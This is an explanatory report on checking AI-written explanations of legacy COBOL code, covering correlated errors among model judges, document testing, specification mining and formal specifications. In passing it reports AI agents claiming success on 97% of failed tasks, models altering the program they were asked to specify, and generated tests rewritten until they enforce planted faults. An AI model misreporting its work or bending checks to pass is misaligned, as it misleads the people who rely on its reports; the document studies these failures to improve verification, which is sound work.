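N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between their outputs, also assumes that errors are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

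Some of these shared failures came from mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which another project had already used and corrected.

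Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of the criticism misrepresented the work. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was fairly modest. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for this one program. They also warned that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not claim that it never works.

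In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and tested the 48 programs that passed a first screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

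Voting improved reliability less in a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

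Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

It is unclear how much using models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, while Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within one company as between companies. Both COBOL studies ran some risk of shared errors. GPT-4o judged explanations that the smaller GPT-4o-mini had polished, and Colombo's method uses an OpenAI judge to compare summaries with one from an OpenAI-based tool. A different kind of judge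 may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialized decision models were also correlated.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but less than one such question would be expected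 if their errors were independent.

None of these experiments measured errors in explanations of COBOL, so the correlation there could be higher or lower than 0.5, but nobody should assume that it is zero. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that their COBOL method cannot detect errors that all the models and the judge share.

### How models rate their own work

It would also help if a model could detect its own failures. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) gave AI agents hundreds of tasks in old languages, nearly half of them in COBOL. The tasks included fixing bugs, adding functions and moving code to other languages. The twelve model-agent combinations completed between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. In 97% of the failures, the agent concluded that it had succeeded.

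Confidence this common provides almost no information about whether an agent's work is correct. Suppose the best agent was as overconfident as the rest, and always expected success when it succeeded. Knowing that it was confident would then raise the chance that its work was correct from 42.5% to only about 43%.

The paper attributes this partly to COBOL, because a program with a wrong field size or deduction often still runs and produces output that looks normal. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed. An agent that only writes an explanation gets even less feedback.

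These results come from Factory, a company that sells a coding agent, and the pass rates are out of date. Factory wrote in April 2026 that performance on legacy tasks was improving rapidly, and newer models such as OpenAI's have since improved further. Higher pass rates mean fewer failures, but they don't show whether models have become better at noticing the failures that remain.

### Choosing what to review first

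Agreement between model judges can't prove an explanation true, but it may help a team decide where to look first. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the questions where they all agreed, and on about 63% of the rest. Independent judges would almost never have been wrong when unanimous, so a 9% error rate is too high to treat unanimity as proof. But a reviewer with limited time would find far more errors by starting with the questions where the judges disagreed.

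Colombo's results also support this use. Specialists accepted 16 of the 17 high-confidence summaries but only 6 of the other 13. If the scores were unrelated to quality, a difference this large in favor of the high-confidence summaries would occur about once in 200 tests.

Disagreement between summaries also shows a programmer where to look, even when the models' errors aren't independent. If the program charges a fee on day 30 according to one summary but not another, at least one summary must be wrong, and the programmer knows which line of code to read. The judge's list of contradictions is more useful here than its score.

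A team that never reviews the explanations at the bottom of the list will miss the errors that all the models share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A team could apply this idea by having specialists check a random sample of the high-confidence explanations. If all 59 explanations in a sample are acceptable, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the high-confidence explanations are unacceptable. The sample should come from the team's own system, because the quality of AI-written comments differed so much between the MUMPS and assembly programs that Diggs and colleagues studied.

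## Checking claims against the code and its runs

If two model judges disagree about whether a customer pays a late fee on day 30, a programmer with a working copy of the program can find out by setting up such an account and running the routine. To check a whole explanation this way, someone has to turn each sentence into something a computer can check, either by running the program or by searching its source code.

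### From a sentence to a test

A sentence about behavior usually contains a condition and a result. The first sentence of the late-fee text can be rewritten as "when an account is 30 or more days overdue, then the fee is 1.5% of its balance, rounded to the nearest cent". A test also needs specific values, so the test writer picks an account that meets the condition, calculates the fee from the sentence, and compares it with the program's fee. Unlike in ordinary testing, the program is the oracle, so a failed test counts against the text rather than the program.

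| Claim | Account tested | Fee expected from the text | Fee from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay 1.5% | 30 days, 1,000.00 | 15.00 | 0.00 |
| Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay 1.5% | 45 days, 1,000.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| The fee is rounded to the nearest cent | 45 days, 1,234.56 | 18.52 | 18.51 |
| Region K is exempt | 45 days, 1,000.00, region K | 0.00 | 0.00 |
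| State law is the reason | No possible test | | |

The results depend heavily on the test values. A test writer who always uses a balance of 1,000.00 will never notice that the program drops fractions of a cent. A random balance reveals this about half the time, so three random balances would all miss it about one time in eight. The overflow is harder to find. The text describes the result as 1.5% of any balance, so 70,000.00 would be a fair test, and the test would fail. But nothing in that description would lead a test writer to try such a large amount.

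### Kang, Milliken and Yoo's experiment

Kang, Milliken and Yoo named this approach "document testing" in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024). They first measured how often AI-written comments are wrong by having StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each comment on 180 public methods (named pieces of code that other code can call) from established Java projects. One author compared all 540 comments with the programmers' own comments and the code, and another independently labeled some of them. A comment counted as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement about the code's behavior or intent. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's were inaccurate. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

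The study then tested nine existing detectors on the 141 GPT-3 comments that could be labeled with confidence. The detectors included tools for finding comments that contradict code, measures of similarity to the programmer's comment, and GPT-3 itself. None gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments.

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3's errors into four types:

| Error | Example | Could a check find it? |
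|---|---|---|
| Invented intent | The comment allows every compression method on a list, but the programmers meant to support only four | Rarely, because the code doesn't show the limit |
| Invented reference | The comment mentions a method called addOption, which the relevant classes don't contain | Yes, by searching the code for the name |
| Missing context | The comment promises that an object includes its position in a file, but the object has no such field | Often, by testing |
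| Misread code | The comment warns of an error for inputs of zero or less, but the code returns "not a number" | Often, by testing |

Document testing is designed for the last two types, which were more common. GPT-3 received the comment, the method's signature (its name and inputs), and some help with setting up a test, including examples of existing tests. It first listed the comment's testable properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", then wrote three tests for each.

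According to one comment, a lookup would return null, Java's marker for "no value", for an unrecognized column. The model wrote a test that looked up "UnknownCol" and checked for null, but the program raised an exception. This failure shows a developer which clause of the comment is wrong and how to reproduce the problem, which a similarity score or a judge's grade does not.

The method was much weaker as a filter for whole comments. Its best ROC-AUC was 0.67, meaning that a randomly chosen accurate comment scored higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One threshold removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the correct ones. If 80 of 100 comments were correct, this threshold would keep about 58 of those and 11 of the 20 inaccurate ones. The share of correct comments would rise only from 80% to 84%, and the team would discard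 about 22 correct comments. The measured results exclude comments whose only errors were invented intents or references.

### Hiding the code from the test writer

Kang and colleagues showed the model only the signature because they feared it would otherwise base its tests on the code instead of the comment. Later experiments support this precaution. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that models choosing a test's expected output mostly choose what the code does, even if the programmer intended something else.

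*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five newer models and a set of faulty Python programs. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty code. Models given both the description and the code did hardly better than with the code alone, so they were mostly ignoring the description. Asking them to reason step by step did not help.

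In that experiment the description was right and the code was wrong. Someone checking an explanation is worried about the reverse, but the same tendency makes the test ineffective. A model given both "30 or more" and `DAYS-LATE > 30` will tend to write a test that expects no fee on day 30, because that is what the code does. The test then passes without revealing that the explanation is wrong.

Automatic repair can cause the same problem. Many test generators revise a failing test until it passes. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 changes to three Python projects and had a model generate tests in this way. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, so they passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a normal generator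 would have discarded those because they failed. In document testing, a team should let the model repair a test that doesn't compile, but never let it change the expected result after seeing the program's output.

It is hard to hide everything about the code from the test writer. A method's name may suggest what it does, and the existing tests that Kang and colleagues supplied as examples may reveal some behavior. For COBOL, a test writer needs the data declarations to construct an input record. These could also suggest useful tests. Someone who sees that the fee has only three digits before the decimal point might try a large balance, but the expected fee still has to come from the explanation.

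### The odds formula

Kang and colleagues combined several test results into one score using Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a text is accurate divided by the probability that it isn't. It multiplies the odds by the probability of the evidence if the text is accurate, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the text is inaccurate.

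Let *p*₁ be the chance that a test passes if the text is accurate, and *p*₂ the chance if it is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds by *p*₁/*p*₂, and each failure by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂). After *a* passes and *b* failures,

new odds = prior odds × (*p*₁/*p*₂)ᵃ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂))ᵇ

As an invented example, suppose four in five explanations are accurate, so the prior odds that an explanation is accurate are 4 to 1. Suppose also that a test passes 80% of the time when the explanation is accurate and 60% of the time when it is inaccurate. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. Five passes and one failure give odds of 4 × (4/3)⁵ × 1/2 ≈ 8.4, which is a probability of about 89%. Three passes and three failures give odds of about 1.19, which is a probability of about 54%.

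Taking logarithms turns the formula into a simple score, *a* − *wb*, where *w* is the number of passes that one failure cancels:

*w* = −log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂)) / log(*p*₁/*p*₂)

With the invented values, *w* is about 2.4. The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the error did not affect the experiment, because it covered a wide range of weights. The best results came with *w* above 10. The paper attributes this to its definition of accuracy, under which a comment with one false statement and nine true ones is inaccurate, even though it can pass most of its tests.

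The formula assumes that the tests are independent once it is known whether the text is accurate, but they often aren't. Kang and colleagues describe a correct comment whose tests nearly all failed because they tried to read a file that didn't exist. If three failures share a cause like this, they should count as one, which raises the probability for three passes and three failures from 54% to 83%. Passes can be redundant too. Testing five accounts that differ only in their round balances provides little more evidence than testing one, and counting them as a single pass lowers the 89% to 73%. Writing three tests for each property makes this worse, because a model that misreads the property will probably misread it in all three.

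The bigger mistake is to let an average hide a failure on a good test. Suppose that the late-fee text passes six tests and fails only on day 30. With the same values, the formula gives a 92% chance that the text is accurate, although the failed test has shown that it is false. The score can help a team decide which texts to look at first, but the failures are more useful, and someone should read each one to decide whether the text or the test is wrong.

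### Newer methods

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) also generates tests from documentation, but adds a step to catch bad tests. If the program fails a test, a model writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone. The tool reports a mismatch only if the new version passes a test that the original fails, and fails none that the original passes.

One of their examples shows why running the program matters. The documentation of a widely used Java method said that the method ignored the difference between capital and small letters, but it didn't. The comparison happened several calls deeper, in code that someone reading the method wouldn't see. When asked whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no. A test that looks for "hell" at the start of "HELLO World!" shows that the documentation is wrong.

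The study compared 71 pieces of Java documentation that were wrong about the code with the developers' corrected versions. Treating any failed test as an alarm found 41 of the 71 mismatches but also raised 27 false alarms. The full method found only 15, with two false alarms. Both occurred because the tests and the new code relied on the same false assumption about something the documentation didn't specify.

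Most documentation in a real project is correct, so many alarms will be false. When one text in ten was wrong, 39% of the full method's alarms were real. That share would fall to about 15% if every failed test raised an alarm. Kiecker and colleagues accept many missed errors to keep false alarms down, because developers stop using tools that waste their time. This tradeoff suits the maintainer of a healthy open-source project. A team about to rewrite a payments system from an explanation has more to lose from a missed error, and may prefer to go through more false alarms.

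*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from a program's outputs and checks them against its documentation. A conventional tool chooses inputs that reach as much of the code as possible and records the outputs. A model then compares each recorded result with the documentation, without the code, and judges whether they agree. To catch careless answers, *METAMON* repeats the question with the opposite result, which should reverse the verdict. On 9,482 examples, half of them from programs with planted faults, 72% of the reported conflicts were real, and the method found 48% of all conflicts.

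The advantage of this approach is that the inputs don't depend on what the text mentions. If a tool happened to record that an account 45 days overdue with a balance of 70,000.00 was charged 50.00, the model would have to compare that with "1.5% of the balance", which would reveal the overflow. The disadvantage is that the final decision depends on a model's judgment rather than a comparison of two numbers.

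### Running claims on COBOL programs

*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) applies the idea to COBOL, using 200 programs of 300 to 5,000 lines from public collections. An AI tool writes documentation for each program, and software searches the documentation for sentences that match fixed patterns, such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z". The software then runs the original program on suitable inputs and calculates the share of claims that hold. An AI model helps to extract claims only if the patterns find fewer than three, and no model judges the result.

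This behavioral score makes up half of the total. Structural completeness, worth 30%, measures how much of the documentation's wording matches the rules, data and calls that conventional tools found in the code. The remaining 20% is for documentation quality:

| Tool | Structure | Documentation quality | Behavior | Total | Total without documentation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | 94 | 96 | 90 | 92 | 91.5 |
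| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 78 | 91 | 90 | 92.9 |
| AWS Transform | 98 | 68 | 91 | 88 | 93.6 |
| IBM Granite 13B | 93 | 72 | 90 | 87 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 71 | 89 | 86 | 90.1 |

(The last column is recalculated from the published scores.)

Nikita and Thiyagarajan's results contradict their conclusion that the specialized tools, Legacy Insights and AWS Transform, significantly outperform general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, scored 90, while AWS Transform scored 88. Legacy Insights leads only because of its score for documentation quality, and drops to third place without it. On behavior, the part that involves running the programs, all five systems are within two points of each other, and the paper reports no margins of error.

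The benchmark's summary page describes documentation quality as "content accuracy", but according to the paper, the benchmark scores a document on whether it has the required headings and valid line references, its reading level, and how many of its words indicate reasons. The last measure could raise the late-fee text's score for "because state law forbids late fees", the one claim that nobody can verify from the code.

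The behavior scores of 89 to 91 cover only claims that the patterns could find. The benchmark's "silence penalty" for vague documents sets the behavioral score to zero only if a document contains no testable claims. In principle, a document could earn full marks for behavior with a single sentence such as "The result is stored in FEE", which fits one of the patterns and is true of the late-fee routine. That document would lose points for structure, and the benchmark gives zero to any document that covers none of the critical rules. But the behavioral score itself measures precision, as Kalohia's figure does, and neither shows whether rules are missing.

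### Checks that read the code

A parser can often check a structural claim without running the program. For the late-fee routine, it can confirm that the exemption comes after the calculation, that the condition is "more than 30", and that the calculation doesn't include ROUNDED. This requires no test data, and the results apply to every account.

In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 AI-written summaries of Python and Java functions and classified the errors. Wrong names accounted for 14% of the errors and wrong data types for 15%, and ordinary software could catch many of both. Another 35% misdescribed what the code does, and 33% were irrelevant or invented context, such as a purpose that nobody could confirm from the code. Their tool has a model check each sentence of a summary using the definitions of the functions and variables the sentence mentions. It worked better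 than 13 other methods, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.48 with human ratings.

Checking references to the code is easier. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) reports that ChatGPT cited files that didn't exist and line numbers that were off by 50 to 200. Its own system checks each citation against the code it retrieved, and the paper claims "zero hallucinations" on that basis. But a sentence with a valid citation can still be false, as with Kalohia's links.

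Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, try to check the reasoning as well. A model translates an explanation into short formal statements, such as "this variable has no initial value at line 375" or "its value flows to line 2538". A logic program then works out whether the conclusion follows. The explanation is correct if two things hold:

code ⇒ claims, and claims ⇒ conclusion

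This method was tested on 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A model explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed only 18 of these, mostly because the translation left out facts from the explanation. Repeating the translation five times and combining the results raised this to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. In a separate test on whether pairs of programs were equivalent, the checker caught six of the model's eight wrong answers.

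However, the system checks only that the conclusion follows from the claims. The paper leaves checking the claims against the code to future work. An explanation of the late-fee routine could say that the program rounds the fee, and infer that a customer with a balance of 1,234.56 owes 18.52. The inference is valid, but the program doesn't round the fee. A COBOL parser could check facts as simple as this one.

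In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) have a model fill in a form with its premises, the path it traced through the code for each test, and its conclusion. They use this form because they consider full formalization impractical for arbitrary codebases. It raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 89% on 170 difficult pairs of code changes, where the model had to predict, without running any code, whether both changes would give the same test results. In one pair, the model had assumed that `format` was the standard Python function. Tracing the call showed that the project defined its own `format`, which would crash. Some of the remaining errors involved paths that the model did not trace fully and library functions whose behavior it guessed from their names.

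A completed form is easier to review than free text, but the model may still fill it in wrongly. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) therefore uses a fixed program, instead of the model, to decide what counts as evidence. The program accepts a positive finding only if it can reproduce the observation itself.

### What these checks miss

Some claims are never tested. They may be about intent, too vague, or phrased in a way the extraction software doesn't recognize. Sometimes the test doesn't compile. Kang and colleagues ignored such tests, and the tool by Kiecker and colleagues reports no mismatch if its tests still don't compile after three repair attempts. An explanation with no reported mismatches may therefore contain many unchecked sentences, and a useful report would list them separately from those that passed.

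Tests can also be wrong. One comment in Kang's study warned that a method was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The model took this to mean that the method no longer worked, and wrote a test that failed even though the comment was correct. Kiecker and colleagues generated 8.4 tests per method on average, and about two of them failed on both the original and the new code, so those two were probably wrong. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), even test suites with both inputs that trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the correct behavior detected at most about 30% of the faults.

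Omissions are a more basic problem, because a test writer who works from the text has no reason to test a rule that it leaves out. Tests sometimes expose an omission by luck. Kiecker and colleagues found a price-setting method whose documentation didn't mention that it returns the change in price. The model treated the result as the new price, and the failed tests exposed the gap. Counting can at least show how much of a program an explanation never mentions. The trade site TechChannel reports that Claude's descriptions named 69% to 86% of the paragraphs in a smaller COBOL program, but only 24% to 35% in a larger one. The article also appears on the blog of Swimm, a software vendor. Even when an explanation names a paragraph, it may leave out the rules inside it. To find those rules, someone has to start from the program instead of the text, for instance by looking for invariants, which are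 conditions that hold every time the program reaches a given point.

Finally, the team has to be able to run the program as it runs in production. Many COBOL programs depend on a mainframe's database, its transaction system and other programs. Nikita and Thiyagarajan could not run those parts, so they checked claims about them against 16 fixed patterns. They ran the rest with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler that may handle an oversized result differently from IBM's. If it does, a true claim that the late-fee program charges 50.00 on a balance of 70,000.00 could fail its test, and a false one could pass. Even with the right compiler, the test writer has to invent the accounts, and a test can't show whether real accounts like them ever reach the routine.

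## Specification mining: recovering rules from code and runs

Specification mining uses a fixed procedure to infer rules from code or from records of its runs, instead of asking a model for a description. Records of the late-fee program's real runs, for example, can show whether any customer has owed the 66,666.67 at which the fee overflows. Mining doesn't start from the explanation, so it can also find rules that the explanation leaves out.

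### How Daikon finds rules

Daikon, one of the most prominent specification miners, looks for invariants. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) describes an early version, and *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a much larger one.

Daikon first adds instructions to the program that write out the values of its variables at certain points, usually the start and end of each procedure. Somebody then runs the program on many inputs. Four runs of the late-fee routine might leave this record:

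| Run | Days overdue | Balance | Region | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1,000.00 | A | 15.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 800.00 | A | 0.00 |
| 3 | 60 | 2,000.00 | K | 0.00 |
| 4 | 90 | 60,000.00 | B | 900.00 |

Next, Daikon forms candidate rules. The 2007 version knows 75 kinds, such as "*x* never changes", "*x* is less than *y*" and "*y* = *ax* + *b*", and tries them on the variables available at each point. In principle, it assumes that every candidate is true until a run contradicts it:

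| Candidate rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The fee is 1.5% of the balance | Run 2 contradicts it |
| Every account more than 30 days overdue pays a fee | Run 3 contradicts it |
| Accounts in region K pay no fee | Survives |
| The fee is never larger than the balance | Survives |
| The fee never exceeds 900.00 | Survives |

Only the first of the three remaining rules is true of the program. The other two are false because a customer with a balance of −200.00 pays 3.00, which is more than the balance, and because the fee can reach 999.99.

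Daikon then filters out patterns that could easily be coincidences. The true rule about region K rests on a single run here, so even that one deserves little trust yet. To decide whether a variable is really never zero, the 1999 version uses a simple calculation. If the recorded values lie in a range of *r* possible numbers that includes zero, and all of them are equally likely, the chance that *v* recorded values all miss zero is

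(1 − 1/*r*)ᵛ

With *r* = 100, this chance is 37% for 100 values but 0.7% for 500. In the 1999 experiments, Daikon reported a pattern if the chance was below 1%. Ernst and colleagues recommended a much lower limit for real use, because a miner that tests millions of candidates would otherwise report thousands of coincidences. Daikon also drops any rule that follows from the others.

The routine's main rule might still be missing from the output. It applies only under a condition, and Daikon finds conditional rules only for conditions on a built-in list or in a file that the user supplies. The user could copy `DAYS-LATE > 30` from the code into that file. Even then, a strict test for *y* = *ax* + *b* would discard the relationship, because the program drops fractions of a cent and a fee of 18.51 isn't exactly 1.5% of 1,234.56.

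### Rules about the order of operations

Some rules concern the order of steps rather than values. For example, a billing system may have to post the day's payments before it calculates late fees. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that recovers such rules from recorded calls between programs and the libraries they use. In one example, a program that accepts network connections has to create a socket (its end of a connection), attach it to an address, listen, accept connections and close the socket. The tool groups the recorded calls that handle the same socket, and a learning program summarizes the groups as a diagram of which call can follow which. The tool then deletes from the diagram the paths that programs rarely take.

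The deletion step relies on a maxim from the project's web page, *Specification Mining*: "Common behavior is correct behavior". If a program occasionally fails to close a socket, the miner should still infer the rule that programs close their sockets. In business software, however, a rare path is often a legitimate exception. If only forty in a million customers are in region K, the deletion step could drop their exemption from the mined rules.

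The maxim also fails when mistakes are common. Ammons and colleagues tried to recover a rule about copying and pasting between windows, which requires a program that claims the selected text to pass on the time of the event that triggered the claim. The miner could not find the rule when trained on all the sample programs at once, because several of them broke it. The researchers then added the programs one at a time, and an expert examined each one that didn't fit the rule learned so far. Five of the 16 programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three used the mechanism for a harmless purpose that the manual had overlooked. The final rule closely matched the manual's, but reaching it took a manual and someone who could tell a bug from an exception, and a legacy system often has neither.

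### What happened and what must happen

If no recorded balance exceeds 60,000.00, the miner may report that the fee never exceeds 900.00. Filtering out coincidences doesn't prevent this, because with a million records the pattern is a fact about the company's customers. The filter removes patterns that arise from having too few records, but it can't detect that the records leave out part of what the program can do.

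Ernst and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran a program that sums lists of numbers on 100 random lists. All the lists had between 7 and 13 elements, so Daikon reported that the length was always in that range, although the program works for any length. On a second set of lists with more varied lengths, Daikon produced almost exactly the rules given in the textbook that the program came from.

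A false limit like this can still be useful. The 900.00 limit explains why nobody has noticed the overflow and shows that it harmed no one in the recorded period. But if developers build the limit into the new program, a customer who owes 65,000.00 will pay 900.00 instead of 975.00.

A prover is software that tries to prove logically that code meets a specification for every input. It can sometimes distinguish rules that hold for the program from patterns that only happen to hold in the data. It should reject the 900.00 limit, because the code allows larger fees. Ernst and colleagues cite earlier experiments with Java programs in which a prover confirmed more than 95% of Daikon's rules.

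A rule may be unintended even if the code forces the program to follow it. For example, if the records include customers in credit, a miner can infer that these customers pay 1.5% of the money the company owes them. A bug that occurs every time looks like a rule rather than an exception to one. Such a rule belongs in a description of what the program does, but including it in a list of business rules for a new system would make an old mistake a requirement.

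### Comparing mined rules with an explanation

A mined rule can support an explanation, contradict it or point to something it omits. Here are three rules that a miner could find in a fuller set of late-fee records, one that includes accounts on day 30 and some very large balances:

| Explanation | Mined rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in region K are exempt | The fee is zero in region K | Supported for the recorded accounts |
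| Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay a fee | The fee is zero at 30 days or fewer | Contradicted |
| No maximum mentioned | The fee never exceeds 999.99 | Possible omission |

The contradiction is the strongest result, because one recorded account that paid nothing on day 30 refutes the text. The support is much weaker, since the next account could behave differently. The third rule proves nothing by itself, but a programmer who wonders why fees stop just below 1,000.00 will probably check the size of the fee field and find the overflow.

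Mined rules have corrected people's explanations in this way. Ernst and colleagues wanted to add a feature to 563 lines of undocumented C. After reading the code, they believed that one loop ran every time the program reached it, but a mined rule implied that it might not. They looked up the runs in which the loop had not started and found that the program was going past the end of a 100-element array, a bug that had produced no error message. They conceded that careful reading and other tools could have revealed everything they learned, but the mined rules drew attention to facts that nobody would have thought to check.

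The drawback is the amount of output. The 1999 version found about 9,000 rules for those 563 lines, many of them uninteresting. Later versions remove far more redundancy, but someone still has to match the remaining rules with sentences in the explanation.

A more serious objection is that the explanation and the mined rules may rest on the same runs. A pipeline might give the model sample accounts along with the code. If the balance owed on every sample account is 60,000.00 or less, the model may write that fees never exceed 900.00, and a miner that uses the same accounts will produce the same rule. This agreement adds no evidence, just as agreement between two model judges adds none when they share an error. A team can reduce this risk by mining records that the model never saw, preferably from a period with unusual activity, such as the end of the tax year. If the model saw only the code,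 agreement with rules from real runs is better evidence, because a misleading variable name can affect the explanation but not the recorded values.

Models can also propose candidate rules. *AgentModernize* asks its model to list constraints such as "order total must equal sum of line items". It rates its confidence in each rule by how clearly the model could extract it, which isn't evidence that the rule holds. A team could test each constraint on recorded orders and discard any that a record contradicts, as Daikon does with its candidates. This would also cover rules outside Daikon's 75 kinds.

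### Deriving rules from the code

Another way to find rules is symbolic execution, in which a tool works through the code with symbols in place of actual values. For the late-fee routine, the tool would start with a balance *b*, *d* days overdue and a region *r*. At each condition it follows both branches and records what must be true on each. It would produce this rule: if *d* > 30 and *r* is not K, the fee is 0.015*b*, cut to fit the fee field; otherwise the fee is zero. This covers every possible account, including ones that never occur in practice, without running the code.

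Loops are harder because a program can go around one any number of times, so the tool can't follow every case separately. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications*, have a model propose these invariants and a prover check them. One of their examples, from old aerospace software, adds up the numbers in a list. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both gave invariants that didn't cover the case where the loop never starts. The paper's tool avoids this by giving the model a template that already includes the condition for entering the loop.

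### Specifications that say nothing

Models can also write whole formal specifications. These usually have a precondition, which states the inputs covered, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. A prover's approval shows only that the program never violates the specification, and a specification can be too weak to be informative. Any program satisfies the postcondition "true", just as "the routine returns a number" is a true but uninformative description of the late-fee routine.

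*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications that a prover had accepted for short Java methods. Models had written about 95% of them. In the full set, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in another 5.6% the model had changed the program it was describing.

An impossible precondition, like an empty postcondition, makes a specification true whatever the code does. "For accounts that are both inside and outside region K, the fee is 7.00" can never be false, because no such account exists. Houdini, an older tool that generates candidates from templates and deletes those that the prover refutes, had the highest acceptance rate in the study. But in 91% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

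Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Basic Specifications?* that a specification may also include axioms, which the prover assumes without proof, so one bad axiom can invalidate the whole result. If a model adds the axiom that every fee is a whole number of dollars, the prover will treat it as true.

### Mutants

Researchers find weak specifications by testing them against mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate change. A useful specification should fit the original but reject most of the faulty copies. For example, a mutant of the late-fee routine could replace `> 30` with `>= 30`, which would charge 15.00 on a balance of 1,000.00 on day 30. The specification "the fee is between 0.00 and 999.99" still holds for this mutant, so it is too weak to detect the change. The specification "the fee is zero at 30 days or fewer" does detect it. Some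 mutants cannot be rejected because they behave exactly like the original. Replacing `> 30` with `>= 31` changes nothing, since the field holds only whole days.

Misu and colleagues describe a method that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The prover accepted a model's specification that required only that a small letter become some capital letter. A program that turned every small letter into Q would satisfy it. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

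They scored three specifications of this method using FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, which made 33 altered copies of the code (mutants) and measured the share that failed the proof. The model's flawed specification scored 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The empty one scored above zero only because the prover couldn't complete a proof for some mutants, which FormalBench counts as detecting the fault. The exact one scored below 1.0 because two mutants behaved like the original.

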